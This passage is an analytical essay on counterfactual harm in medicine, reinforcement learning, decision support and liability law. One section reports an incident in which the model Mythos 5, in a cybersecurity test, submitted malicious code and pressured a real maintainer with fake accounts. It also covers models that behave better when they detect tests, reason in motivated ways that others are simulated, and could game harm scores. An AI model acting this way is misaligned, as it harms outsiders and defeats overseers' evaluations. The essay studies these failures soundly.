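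Koch and Imai reply that Sawant and Stensrud have combined three separate choices. If a result includes what the alternative would have done, then taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is a different result from taking strong antibiotics instead of weak ones. No result appears twice, so the choices don't form a circle. This is formally correct, but it won't satisfy a doctor who has to choose one drug. For that doctor, Koch and Imai suggest a utility that depends on the potential outcomes under all three options, which always gives a consistent ranking.

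With such a utility, the ranking of two options can depend on a third option that the agent doesn't choose. This isn't necessarily irrational. The judge who objects to needless detention compares supervision with detention partly by how many people would have stayed out of trouble if released, even when the judge releases nobody.

### Where "first, do no harm" comes from

If harm aversion is coherent but leads to more deaths, it needs a moral argument. Its defenders often cite "first, do no harm", but Mikhaeil (2026) finds in *The Application Matters* that the maxim's origins give them little support. It isn't in the Hippocratic Oath or any other Hippocratic text. In a history of the phrase that advocates of counterfactual utilities often cite, Cedric Smith traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. The maxim therefore doesn't come from a larger ethical system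 that would explain how to apply it.

Taken literally, "do no harm" is bad advice. The American physician Louis Lasagna wrote that following it would mean having "to deny important therapy to everyone", since only useless remedies are sure to do no harm. He wanted doctors to balance possible gains against possible harms, and Mikhaeil acknowledges that advocates of counterfactual utilities want that too. Because nobody can follow the maxim literally, we can't use it to decide whether harms should have extra weight.

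The Hippocratic text *Epidemics* does contain a similar line, which tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads it as describing a physician's character and relationship with each patient. Mikhaeil draws on Lynn Jansen's interpretation, in which a physician may want to improve a patient's life in general but, as a professional, rejects anything that would damage the patient's health. Mikhaeil concludes that the line expresses respect for each patient and doesn't constrain optimal decisions. Statisticians should estimate benefits and risks, and patients should weigh them by their own values.

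This is a good reason not to treat the maxim as evidence for a particular λ. The older line may still contain an asymmetry, because "at least" suggests that a physician who can't help has failed less badly than one who does harm. But nothing in the line suggests that harm is measured against what would otherwise have happened to the same patient.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A better argument for harm aversion is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to give that person's organs to five others, even though four more people would live. If they are right, saving more people doesn't always justify an action, and the 20 extra deaths aren't enough to rule out treatment 1. One reader of Mikhaeil's essay rejected the distinction for doctors, replying that a physician can cause or prevent harm either by acting or by not acting,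 and is responsible in both cases.

The distinction may explain the reactions to the guns and the snakebite better than the difference between chance and settled facts. With either gun, you pull the trigger and the bullet kills you. Neither choice merely allows a death, so there is no reason to give deaths with the new gun extra weight. With the snakebite, an untreated patient dies of the venom, while a treated patient may die of the antivenom the doctor injected.

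But counterfactual harm doesn't distinguish the harm a doctor does from the harm a doctor allows. Treatment 2 kills every patient who is allergic to it, but counterfactual harm includes only the half who would have lived without it. And if treatment is the default, counterfactual harm includes patients who die because a doctor withheld it, although most people would say the doctor allowed those deaths.

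Someone who mainly wants doctors not to kill could penalise deaths from allergic reactions to a drug. When the cause of death is visible, the penalty depends only on what happened, so a trial can measure its average. This is harder when a drug raises the risk of a common cause of death, such as a heart attack, because we can't tell from any single death whether the drug caused it.

The surgeon's case also differs from most medical decisions because the person who dies gains nothing from it. With treatment 3, each patient accepts a risk from the drug in return for a better chance of living, and the doctor can ask whether the patient wants to. A patient who dreads dying of a drug more than dying of a disease can take treatment 1 instead. Mueller and Pearl's drug is closer to the surgeon's case if doctors give it to every man, because the men who would have declined it bear the losses and other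 men get the gains. That is a good reason to object even though more men survive overall, and it doesn't depend on an untestable comparison, because the trial and the survey together show which group loses.

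## What do AI systems designed to avoid harm compute?

An AI system that avoids harm needs a number for it, whereas a doctor can prefer treatment 1 without calculating anything. Some designers get the number from an assumed causal model or a simulator. Others compare the system's answer with one that a person recorded beforehand, or replace harm with an average that experiments can measure.

### Harm-averse reinforcement learning

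In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of its environment to collect the most reward over time. The usual method relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues subtract a harm penalty at every step:

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λ × h(a, s, s′) + γ × V(s′)].

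Here s is the current state, s′ the next state, R the reward, γ (gamma) a discount on later rewards, and V(s′) the value of continuing from s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The harm h has the same form as before, with rewards in place of utilities and the default action taken from the same state. In the paper's suggested application, an agent chooses treatments for depression, and the default is whatever the standard treatment rules prescribe.

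The penalty misses some delayed harm. Suppose a drug destroys a patient's liver today, the patient dies next week whatever the doctor does then, and the reward depends only on survival. In the first step the patient is still alive, so the drug doesn't reduce the reward. In the second step the default treatment wouldn't have saved the patient either. The penalty is zero in both steps, so the death lowers the agent's reward but adds no penalty for harm.

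Treatment records can supply the probabilities P(s′ | a, s), but calculating h also requires a causal model. A common choice is the Gumbel-max model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) criticise it in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* as only one of many models that fit the same probabilities. In their example, a process moved from state A to state B, and we want to know where it would have gone had it started in B. From B it normally goes to A 40% of the time and to C 60%. Given the observed move, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1 for either answer. The Gumbel-max model gives 35% for A and 65% for C. Lally and colleagues object that C shouldn't become more likely, because it was possible from A and didn't happen. They add an assumption that prevents this increase and gives 40% and 60%.

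They also keep an assumption called counterfactual stability, which the Gumbel-max model satisfies. Under this assumption, a different outcome would have occurred only if the other action makes that outcome more likely relative to the one observed. Without treatment, death is 2.5 times as likely as on treatment 2 (50% against 20%), while survival is only 0.625 times as likely. The assumption therefore implies that everyone who dies on treatment 2 would also have died untreated, so the harm is zero. When there are two outcomes, the harm is also zero for any other treatment that raises survival, unless the state records something like robustness. An agent that relied on this assumption would calculate no harm for treatment 2, the drug the penalty is supposed to discourage.

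Dropping the assumptions doesn't help much, because the range for each step then tends to be very wide and the uncertainty compounds over many steps. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore keeps both assumptions when it extends the method to probabilities estimated from limited data.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the missing information into a single number that the user must supply. Their penalty is a weight times the harm rate, the probability that a person's outcome at a given step is worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. If outcomes follow bell curves,

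harm rate = Φ((r₀ − r₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r₁ and r₀ are the average outcomes under the chosen and reference actions, and σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations. Data can supply all of these. They can't supply ρ, which here is the correlation between one person's outcomes under the two actions. If the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1.

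Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ, and do so with simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, where the agent chooses among four groups of drug combinations. With ρ at 0 and a penalty weight of 5, the estimated harm rate falls from 27% to 8%, and the average outcome falls by 16%. The reductions in harm are also large at the other two values of ρ. However, the policy that ignores harm has the same harm rate, 26.8%, at all three values. By the formula, that rate should change with ρ even though the policy doesn't, so the published figures don't seem to show how much the estimate of harm depends on the assumed ρ. The theoretical guarantees also take ρ as given, so more data won't correct a wrong value.

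Someone who doesn't want to assume a correlation can limit the worst case instead, as *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* does for changes to an existing policy.

### Simulators with fixed noise

In a simulator, engineers can see the outcome of the action not taken, because all the randomness comes from numbers the program draws. They can save those numbers, return the simulation to an earlier state, and run it again with a different action. Repeating this many times gives the joint distribution of potential outcomes inside the simulator.

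Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use this to train simulated vehicles. Safe reinforcement learning often penalises every collision, and training raises the penalty until collisions stop. But a vehicle that is already skidding towards a wall may hit it whatever it does, and then the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalise a vehicle only for doing worse than a default policy, which is to brake as hard as possible. They compare three ways of doing this:

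- The vehicle's average violation of the safety limits, over all starting positions, must be no worse than the default's.
- The same must hold from every state the vehicle visits.
- The vehicle must do no counterfactual harm, meaning that its violations must be no worse than the default's under the same noise.

The first two are interventional because they compare averages under two policies. To compute the third, the program replays the saved noise with the default policy in control for only four or five steps (2.5 seconds for one of the vehicles). It then switches to a learned estimate of how the default policy performs on average.

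Each method was tested on a rover driving round a U-shaped track with uncertain grip and on a lorry parking a trailer. Each constraint came in two versions, one limiting the size of violations and the other limiting their probability. The table shows how often the trained vehicles caused harm.

| Constraint | Rover, size | Rover, probability | Lorry, size | Lorry, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
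| Average over starting positions | 6% | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| Average from every state | 5% | 3% | 14% | 18% |
| Counterfactual harm | 5% | 2% | 11% | 17% |

The harm constraint does best or ties for best in every column, but it increases training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry. The largest improvement, from 23% to 14%, comes from comparing averages at every state, which doesn't require fixed noise.

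Vaskov and colleagues note that one can always write a random process as a fixed function of the state, the action and some noise. But usually many such functions fit the same process, and they can give different amounts of harm. Here are three ways to program a simulator of a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, where u and v are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Untreated patient lives if | Treated patient lives if | Harm |
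|---|---|---|
| u is below 0.5 | u is below 0.8 | 0 |
| u is below 0.5 | v is below 0.8 | 0.1 |
| u is below 0.5 | u is above 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three programs match the results of any trial, and together they cover the whole range of harm that a trial allows. Engineers can check a simulator by comparing its survival or collision rates with real ones, but this doesn't test which random numbers the actions share. The simulator gives an exact figure for harm only because a programmer chose which ones they share, perhaps without noticing.

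The choice is sometimes easy to defend. The road's grip doesn't depend on whether the rover brakes or steers, so the simulator should keep it the same for both. It is less clear that random errors in the rover's steering would have been the same if it had braked instead. For patients, the programmer would have little basis for the choice, because much of what determines survival is unknown.

### Systems that narrow a person's options

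AI systems can also do harm when they advise people. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help someone classify an image by showing a shortlist of labels from which the person must choose. The shortlist can raise accuracy by removing tempting wrong answers, but it does harm whenever someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system.

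If the correct label isn't on the shortlist, the person is certain to fail. This is one of the special cases where one action has a certain outcome, so researchers can measure the harm exactly before anyone uses the system. They ask people to classify images without help and count the correct answers that the shortlist would have excluded.

If the correct label is on the shortlist, the person might still be right alone and wrong with the system. Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions about these cases:

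- Counterfactual monotonicity: removing wrong labels never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. The harm is then exactly the share of right answers that the shortlist excludes. No experiment can test this assumption.
- Interventional monotonicity: removing wrong labels never lowers the average success rate on an image. An experiment can test this, but it gives only a range for harm. The lower limit is the same share of excluded right answers, and the upper limit adds every case in which the person is wrong alone and the correct label is on the shortlist.

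The researchers used data from people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The data included 32,431 predictions by 145 people working unaided and 194,407 predictions by 2,751 people who were given shortlists of categories. On the most distorted images in the analysis, unaided people were right 77% of the time. Under the untestable assumption, the shortlists chosen by the method typically kept harm below a set limit of 1% or 5%. Every system that removed any categories did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit. On easier images, improving accuracy conflicted little with limiting harm.

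Data on people using shortlists supported the testable assumption, except when the task was very easy. There were too few predictions to check it image by image, so the researchers grouped images by difficulty. But the range the assumption gives for harm is often wide. For one classifier, the upper limit was about 23% for every length of shortlist, including a list of all 16 labels, which removes nothing and so does no harm. With every label available, the upper limit equals the share of images that people get wrong alone, which is 23%, because the average success rates don't rule out that a different 23% of answers would be wrong with the system.

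*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a person who accepts every recommendation from a more accurate AI. The expected benefit from outcomes is positive and doesn't depend on how often the AI and the person would disagree. The score for counterfactual outcomes is negative and gets worse as they disagree more. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If the AI is right whenever the person is, accepting its advice does no harm. If they are never both wrong, accepting it turns 10% of answers from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in both cases.

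### Answers recorded before the AI acts

Unlike a treated patient's survival without treatment, a person's unaided answer is observable if we ask for it before the AI gives its own. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses this order. A person first lists the answers they consider plausible, and the AI then adds or removes some. The method limits how often the AI removes the correct answer from a list that contained it. The paper's term for this is counterfactual harm, but both lists exist for the same case, just as the college's separate models for admissions and scholarships can both run on one applicant, so we can observe the harm once we know the correct answer.

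The method can enforce its limit without an untestable assumption, but interpreting the result as harm compared with having no AI requires one. People who know that an AI will revise their list may take less care over it, or may list more answers than they would alone. The online version is designed for this adaptation and keeps its guarantee when it happens, but the guarantee still refers to the list the person wrote.

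*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations with language models. After each problem, the program checks the AI's lists against the correct answer and becomes stricter if the AI dropped that answer. Over many problems, the share of problems with a harmful omission settles at or below the chosen limit, whatever the people do.

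In one experiment, 50 people saw cluttered images for one second each and estimated how many shapes they contained, for a total of 1,000 images. A language model saw a degraded version of each image and suggested a list of counts. In the group with a 5% limit on harm, people who began with the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time if the AI's list included it, and 35.3% of the time if the list left it out. Some of this gap could arise because people and the AI struggle with the same images. The better evidence is that people randomly assigned to an AI with a 30% limit gave up right answers more often than those assigned to one with a 5% limit.

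The limit applies only to the AI's lists. An AI could satisfy it by keeping the right answer on its list and still argue the person out of that answer in the chat. Measuring that harm would require comparing the person's final answer with the one they gave before the conversation, which is also possible from the records.

According to Lally and colleagues, researchers also compute counterfactuals for language models, again by assuming a specific causal model. A developer who controls the random numbers a language model uses to pick its words can rerun it with a different instruction and the same numbers. This shows what the model would have written, but not how the user would have reacted, because the developer has no saved random numbers for the user's reaction.

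### Costs and side effects

The classical approach to safety in reinforcement learning limits a policy's expected total cost, where the designer decides what counts as a cost. The designer can estimate this total by running the policy, without a default action or a causal model of individuals. The limit doesn't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Damage the agent couldn't have prevented also counts toward the limit, which is the problem Vaskov and colleagues set out to solve.

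Measuring an agent's effects against what would happen if it did nothing predates the harm-penalised utility. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be after inaction. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead penalises any increase or decrease in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

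A penalty of this kind can differ from counterfactual harm when it compares predicted averages. Suppose 100 vases stand on a shaky shelf, and 50 will fall and break if a robot does nothing. The robot can't tell which 50. It can brace the shelf, which saves 30 of those 50 and breaks none. Or it can carry all the vases to another room, dropping 20 at random, 10 of which would have stayed on the shelf.

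| | Brace the shelf | Carry the vases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a vase survives inaction | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a vase survives the action | 80% | 80% |
| Penalty for a lower chance | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for any change in the chance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual harm | 0 | 0.1 |

Neither penalty distinguishes the two actions, and the penalty for any change also discourages the robot from saving vases. If the robot could see which 50 vases were stable, the average penalty for a lower chance would equal the counterfactual harm, for the same reason that a test for robustness would reveal the harm of treatment 2.

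Counterfactual harm also raises the problem of choosing a baseline. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, a robot could rescue a vase, collect its reward and then smash the vase without penalty, since the vase would have broken anyway. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* avoids this with a stepwise baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each moment. The harm-averse Bellman equation is also stepwise, so it would penalise smashing the rescued vase.

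Doing nothing can be a poor default even then. A self-driving car that stops steering may crash, so the car wouldn't be penalized for causing the same crash if its actions were compared with inaction. The 2018 paper suggests following the road as a better baseline, but notes that such a baseline is hard to define for all tasks at once. Later researchers choose one for each task. Vaskov and colleagues use hard braking, and Li and colleagues use a reference treatment or an existing policy.

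## By which standard should an AI agent's conduct be judged?

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose treatments, and a patient dies. People may ask which treatment the system should have chosen, whether the hospital should have been using the system, and whether the system harmed this patient. Experiments can largely answer the first two questions, because they concern many similar patients. The third depends on what would have happened to this patient under a different treatment, which nobody can observe, though a court may still have to decide it.

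| Judgement | Evidence if outcome probabilities are the standard | Evidence if counterfactual harm is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to choose | Survival rates for patients like this one | The same rates and a causal model |
| Whether to deploy the system | Survival rates with and without it, group by group | The share of patients who do worse because of it |
| Whether it harmed this patient | Whether its choice lowered the patient's chances, given what was known | The probability that this patient, who died, would otherwise have lived |

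### Choosing an action

Dawid and Senn's rule is to pick the treatment with the best chance of recovery. It also covers rationing, which matters for a system that manages a whole ward. If there are too few doses for everyone, they would give them to the patients whose chance of recovery the drug raises most. No other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries.

A harm-averse system may be unable to rank the patients. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups survive untreated, and the drug raises survival to 80% in one group and 85% in the other. Dawid and Senn's rule sends the doses to the 85% group, which saves five more people per 100 doses. A system with a λ of 1 should do the opposite if the drug harms nobody in the 80% group and more than 5% of the 85% group. The trial results are consistent with either ranking, so the system has to assume something about how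 the drug works before it can allocate the doses.

The best argument for letting the system consider counterfactual harm when it chooses an action is consistency. Richens and colleagues use one quantity both to say how much harm an action did and to predict how much it will do. If the hospital will hold the system responsible for patients who would otherwise have lived, it seems odd to forbid the system to take them into account in advance.

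People often compensate others for losses even when the risk was right to take. A government can pay the few people a vaccine injures without giving those injuries double weight when it decides whether to vaccinate. So one can care about counterfactual harm after the event and still choose actions by the probabilities of their outcomes. Choosing this way also avoids the extra deaths that harm aversion can cause.

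### Approving a system

A regulator who judges an AI system by outcome probabilities can randomly assign patients to the system or to ordinary care and compare the results. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that under a counterfactual standard, nobody can evaluate or compare policies by direct observation, because no patient ever learns how well they did by that standard.

The regulator could still ask for proof that the share of patients harmed stays below some limit, say 5%, since trials do narrow that share to a range.

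| | Deaths without the system | Deaths with the system | Possible harm | Provably below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly disease | 50% | 20% | 0–20% | No |
| Mild disease, good system | 4% | 3% | 0–3% | Yes |
| Mild disease, bad system | 1% | 4% | 3–4% | Yes |

The limit on harm would block a system that saves 30 patients in every 100 and approve one that quadruples the death rate. The share of patients harmed can't exceed the share who die with the system, so any system with few deaths passes easily, whether or not it improves survival. The limit makes sense only alongside a survival requirement, and even then it would mostly penalise systems for treating deadly diseases.

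Counterfactual reasoning is more useful to the regulator as a source of questions than as a standard for judging conduct. If a drug's side effects occur in patients who would have recovered without it, the regulator should want to know before the system moves to a hospital with more such patients. Researchers can use survival rates to settle this once they can identify those patients.

### Replaying an incident

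Investigators can also test an agent after something has gone wrong by putting it back in the same situation many times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was told to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had internet access and acted against real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43. In the worst, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

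*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the full technical report. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, changed information in it, and let the model continue while another program imitated the internet. The model attacked in every run, even with 16 changes suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

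These are interventional frequencies about the agent. The researchers set one condition, kept the rest of the summary the same, and counted the attacks, much as in a drug trial. A deployment decision needs this kind of evidence, and here it is quite damning, because information about who would be hurt made no difference to the attack rate.

Here we can also draw a conclusion about single runs from the frequencies, because the outcome is certain under one of the conditions. If the model always attacks without the instruction and attacks 12% of the time with it, then the instruction would have stopped 88% of the attacks that happened without it. The figure is rough, since it comes from 25 simulated runs, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about noise.

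The replays can't show what would have happened to the people affected. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and someone who used the software had lost their files. Replays could show that the agent would probably have left the project alone under a clearer instruction, but not that this person would still have the files. Neither the maintainer nor the users take part in a replay, and another attacker or a broken disk might have destroyed the files anyway.

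Replays also predict an agent's conduct only if the agent behaves the same way outside them. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the drop reflects better behaviour.

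### One death

Suppose a patient died after one of the two treatments. The causal model puts the probability that this patient would have lived untreated at 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 2. The trial alone shows only that the share of patients harmed is between 0 and 0.2. Dividing that share by the 0.2 who die gives a probability between 0 and 1. Even a trial with a million patients could not tell us whether the drug caused all of the deaths or none of them.

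In general, let d₀ be the death rate without treatment and d₁ the death rate with it. For a patient like those in the trial who dies on the treatment, the probability of having lived without it is

at least max(0, 1 − d₀/d₁) and at most min(1, (1 − d₀)/d₁).

| Deaths untreated | Deaths treated | Probability that the patient would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0 to 1 |
| 2% | 1% | 0 to 1 |
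| 1% | 3% | 0.67 to 1 |
| 95% | 90% | 0 to 0.06 |
| 0% | 3% | 1 |

In the row with death rates of 2% and 1%, the trial proves that treatment harms at most 1% of patients, which may be all a regulator needs. But it gives no information about whether the treatment caused any particular death, and following more patients doesn't help. Evidence that is good enough for approving a system can therefore be useless for judging a single case.

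An autopsy might, but after treatment 2 it would show only that the patient was allergic, which leaves the probability at 0.5.

### How courts decide

The usual legal test of causation is counterfactual. A defendant caused an injury if it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the conduct more likely than not caused the injury in this sense. The court can't run an experiment to settle the question, so it needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

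Trial data alone meet this standard only when the lower limit is above one half, which happens when the treatment more than doubles the death rate. Some American courts have used a doubling of the risk as a threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. This threshold is sound for proving causation, but a treatment that falls below it may still have caused deaths. Treatment 2, for example, cuts the death rate by more than half, yet half of the patients who die on it would have lived untreated.

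The standard also gives strange totals for treatment 2. Suppose the disease and the allergy would kill at about the same time, and ignore fault for now. Of 1,000 patients, 200 die, and each family can show a probability of exactly 0.5, which isn't more likely than not. All 200 families lose, although 100 of them are right. If 51% of patients were robust instead of 50%, all 200 would win, although only 102 would be right. Awarding each family damages in proportion to the probability would give the right total in both cases.

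Some courts have instead treated a lowered chance as an injury in itself, under a doctrine called loss of chance. In *Herskovits v Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and the Supreme Court of Washington let the claim go to a jury. By the formula above, the probability that a patient who died after such a delay would have lived with a prompt diagnosis is between 0.19 and 0.52. But the loss of 14 percentage points is just the difference between two survival rates, so loss of chance is close to what an interventionist would want the law to compensate. Families of patients who died on treatment 2 would receive nothing under this doctrine, because that treatment raised every patient's chance as far as anyone knew.

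The House of Lords took the other view in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A hospital failed for five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and by then permanent disability was certain. With prompt treatment he would have had a 25% chance of avoiding it. The trial judge awarded a quarter of the full damages, and the Lords reduced this to nothing. They reasoned that when he arrived at the hospital, the damage to his blood vessels either was or was not already too great for treatment to prevent the disability, and that it probably was. This treats the boy like the coin that has landed out of sight. The reasoning is natural for an existing injury, but it would not suit a case in which the outcome was still a matter of chance.

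### An interventionist reading of malpractice law

Supporters of counterfactual methods have cited the but-for test as evidence that the law supports their view. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that it may not. On one interpretation of American malpractice law, a doctor is liable only if it could have been determined at the time of treatment that the bad outcome would not occur but for the doctor's actions. Even a high probability is not enough, so the patient must have been certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it. Each of these is the probability of an outcome under one action, which means the law could reach the same verdicts without counterfactual language.

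The logic is right, since a table with two certain outcomes has only one possible interior. But the argument depends on the law requiring certainty, and the usual civil standard is "more likely than not". At that threshold of one half, the verdict can depend on the table's interior, so two drugs with identical survival rates can lead to different verdicts. Courts also use evidence that emerged after treatment, such as an autopsy, whereas Sarvet and Stensrud consider only what was known beforehand. If the law did require certainty in advance, it would hold hardly any doctors liable, because few give a drug to someone who is sure to die of it and sure to live without it.

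Sarvet and Stensrud state the certainty requirement only as a condition ("if liability requires" it), so they may be arguing about a very narrow rule rather than making a mistake. An interventionist who wants to explain existing law would do better to start from loss of chance and the doubling of risk.

### Presumptions in the EU directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) uses presumptions to deal with missing evidence. It applies from 9 December 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025). Member states must pass their own laws by then, and some are late. The Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

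In the text that the Council of the EU published, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect without the claimant having to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and in judging this a court must consider any ability the product has to go on learning after its release. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

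- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

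The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

EU courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In a 2017 ruling about a vaccine, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without a scientific consensus. Failure rates can establish a defect under the pacemaker ruling because it assesses the group, but courts still have to infer whether a product harmed a particular person.

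A presumption settles who loses when nobody can show what would have happened, and the directive puts much of that risk on the manufacturer, on the ground that manufacturers know more about their products. This seems a sensible answer to the problem of the two treatments. The maker of treatment 1 could rebut a claim with evidence that the drug leaves the disease to run its course in patients it doesn't cure. The maker of treatment 2 would find a claim harder to rebut. But the directive gives no number for "likely", so it is unclear whether a probability of 0.5 would be enough.

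Under the directive, the defect must have caused the damage, so the natural comparison is with the same product without the defect. If a court decided that the allergen made treatment 2 defective, it would ask what would have happened with a version without the allergen. In the model of Richens and colleagues, that version would have cured everyone, so the defect caused all 200 deaths, not just 100.

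The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. Alice couldn't use the directive to recover her losses, even though her investment assistant is the easiest case in which to calculate what would have happened. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and its lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

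### Who chooses the causal model

The formula of Richens and colleagues takes a causal model and a default action as inputs, so whoever chooses them largely determines the score. Suppose a developer has to report the probability that its system caused a death on treatment 2.

| Comparison | Assumption about the allergy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Occurs only in patients who would have died anyway | 0 |
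| No treatment | Independent of robustness | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | Independent of robustness and resistance | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 without the allergen | Any | 1 |

Every row is consistent with the trial results. A developer could honestly pick the top row and might be able to defend that choice on technical grounds, since the stability assumption common in reinforcement learning also implies that treatment 2 harms nobody. A claimant's expert would pick a lower row. Standard clinical practice is a reasonable default in medicine, but there may be no standard practice yet for a new kind of AI system.

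If an agent learns its own causal model and training rewards a low harm score, the agent can improve its score either by doing less harm or by acquiring a model in which the same actions count as less harmful. Outcome data would not correct the second change if the old and new models predicted the same outcomes. This argument is based on how the score works, and how strongly training would push agents toward such a model is an open question.

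The replays of Mythos 5 give some reason to take it seriously. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often answered that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons that didn't support that conclusion. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also have. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favour the same conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from a drive to complete tasks, though they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect. An agent that calculated harm from such beliefs would find none, because a simulated person can't be made worse off.

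People can manipulate outcome statistics too. A developer can try a system on patients who suit it, or avoid ordering medical tests that would make a patient's risk a relevant feature and so make a choice count as interventionist harm. An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. A regulator who suspects any of this can run another trial, with other patients or a better-disguised test, and may get a different result. But if two teams calculate different amounts of harm from causal models that fit the same data, no further trial of the same kind will show which is right.

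A regulator can limit the damage by fixing the default action before deployment, asking for the whole range of harm alongside any single figure, and requiring evidence about the mechanism from anyone who claims to know where in that range the true value lies. Someone other than the developer or the agent should choose the model. These steps don't make the chosen model true, but they prevent people from choosing it after the deaths are known.

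### One standard or several

Someone who wants outcome probabilities to govern every judgement can argue that an agent should be judged by what it could have known. Suppose a court compared each death with what the other treatment would have done. A patient who died on either treatment would have had an 80% chance of surviving on the other, so the system's choice would more likely than not have caused each death. And if the developer had to pay for every patient the system harmed but earned nothing for those it saved, the developer would spend least by having the system treat nobody.

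This is a strong objection to liability for causation alone, but the interventionist verdict is an incomplete account of what happened to the patient. A robust patient who gets treatment 2 against a clear test result and survives has suffered interventionist harm but has nothing to be compensated for. Someone who wants to judge agents by counterfactual harm can say that victims and their families care about the difference the agent made, and that this difference can't be determined from the quality of the choice alone.

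In negligence law, a court asks separately whether the defendant took due care, which depends on what was known at the time, and whether the lack of care caused the injury. A doctor is therefore liable for a patient's death only if the doctor was careless and the patient would otherwise have survived. The same division suits AI agents. The agent would choose its actions, and people would decide whether to deploy it, using outcome probabilities broken down by every measurable feature. The counterfactual question would arise only after a death or injury, and only if the system was defective or someone had been careless.

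A supporter of Richens and colleagues could object that this division lets an agent prefer treatment 2 to treatment 1 whenever the survival rates are equal. That is true unless someone knows which patients treatment 2 puts at risk. Dawid and Senn could object that the court would still rely on a number that nobody can test.

But a mistake in that number does different damage when an agent relies on it than when a court does. An agent with the wrong causal model gives patients the wrong drug, and the mistake may never show up in the survival rates, whereas a court with the wrong model makes the wrong party pay for a death that has already happened. The court's mistake is still unjust, and it affects how cautious developers are in future. An agent can avoid relying on the number by choosing treatments by survival rates, but a court can't avoid the risk by declining to answer, because dismissing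 the claim also decides who bears the loss.
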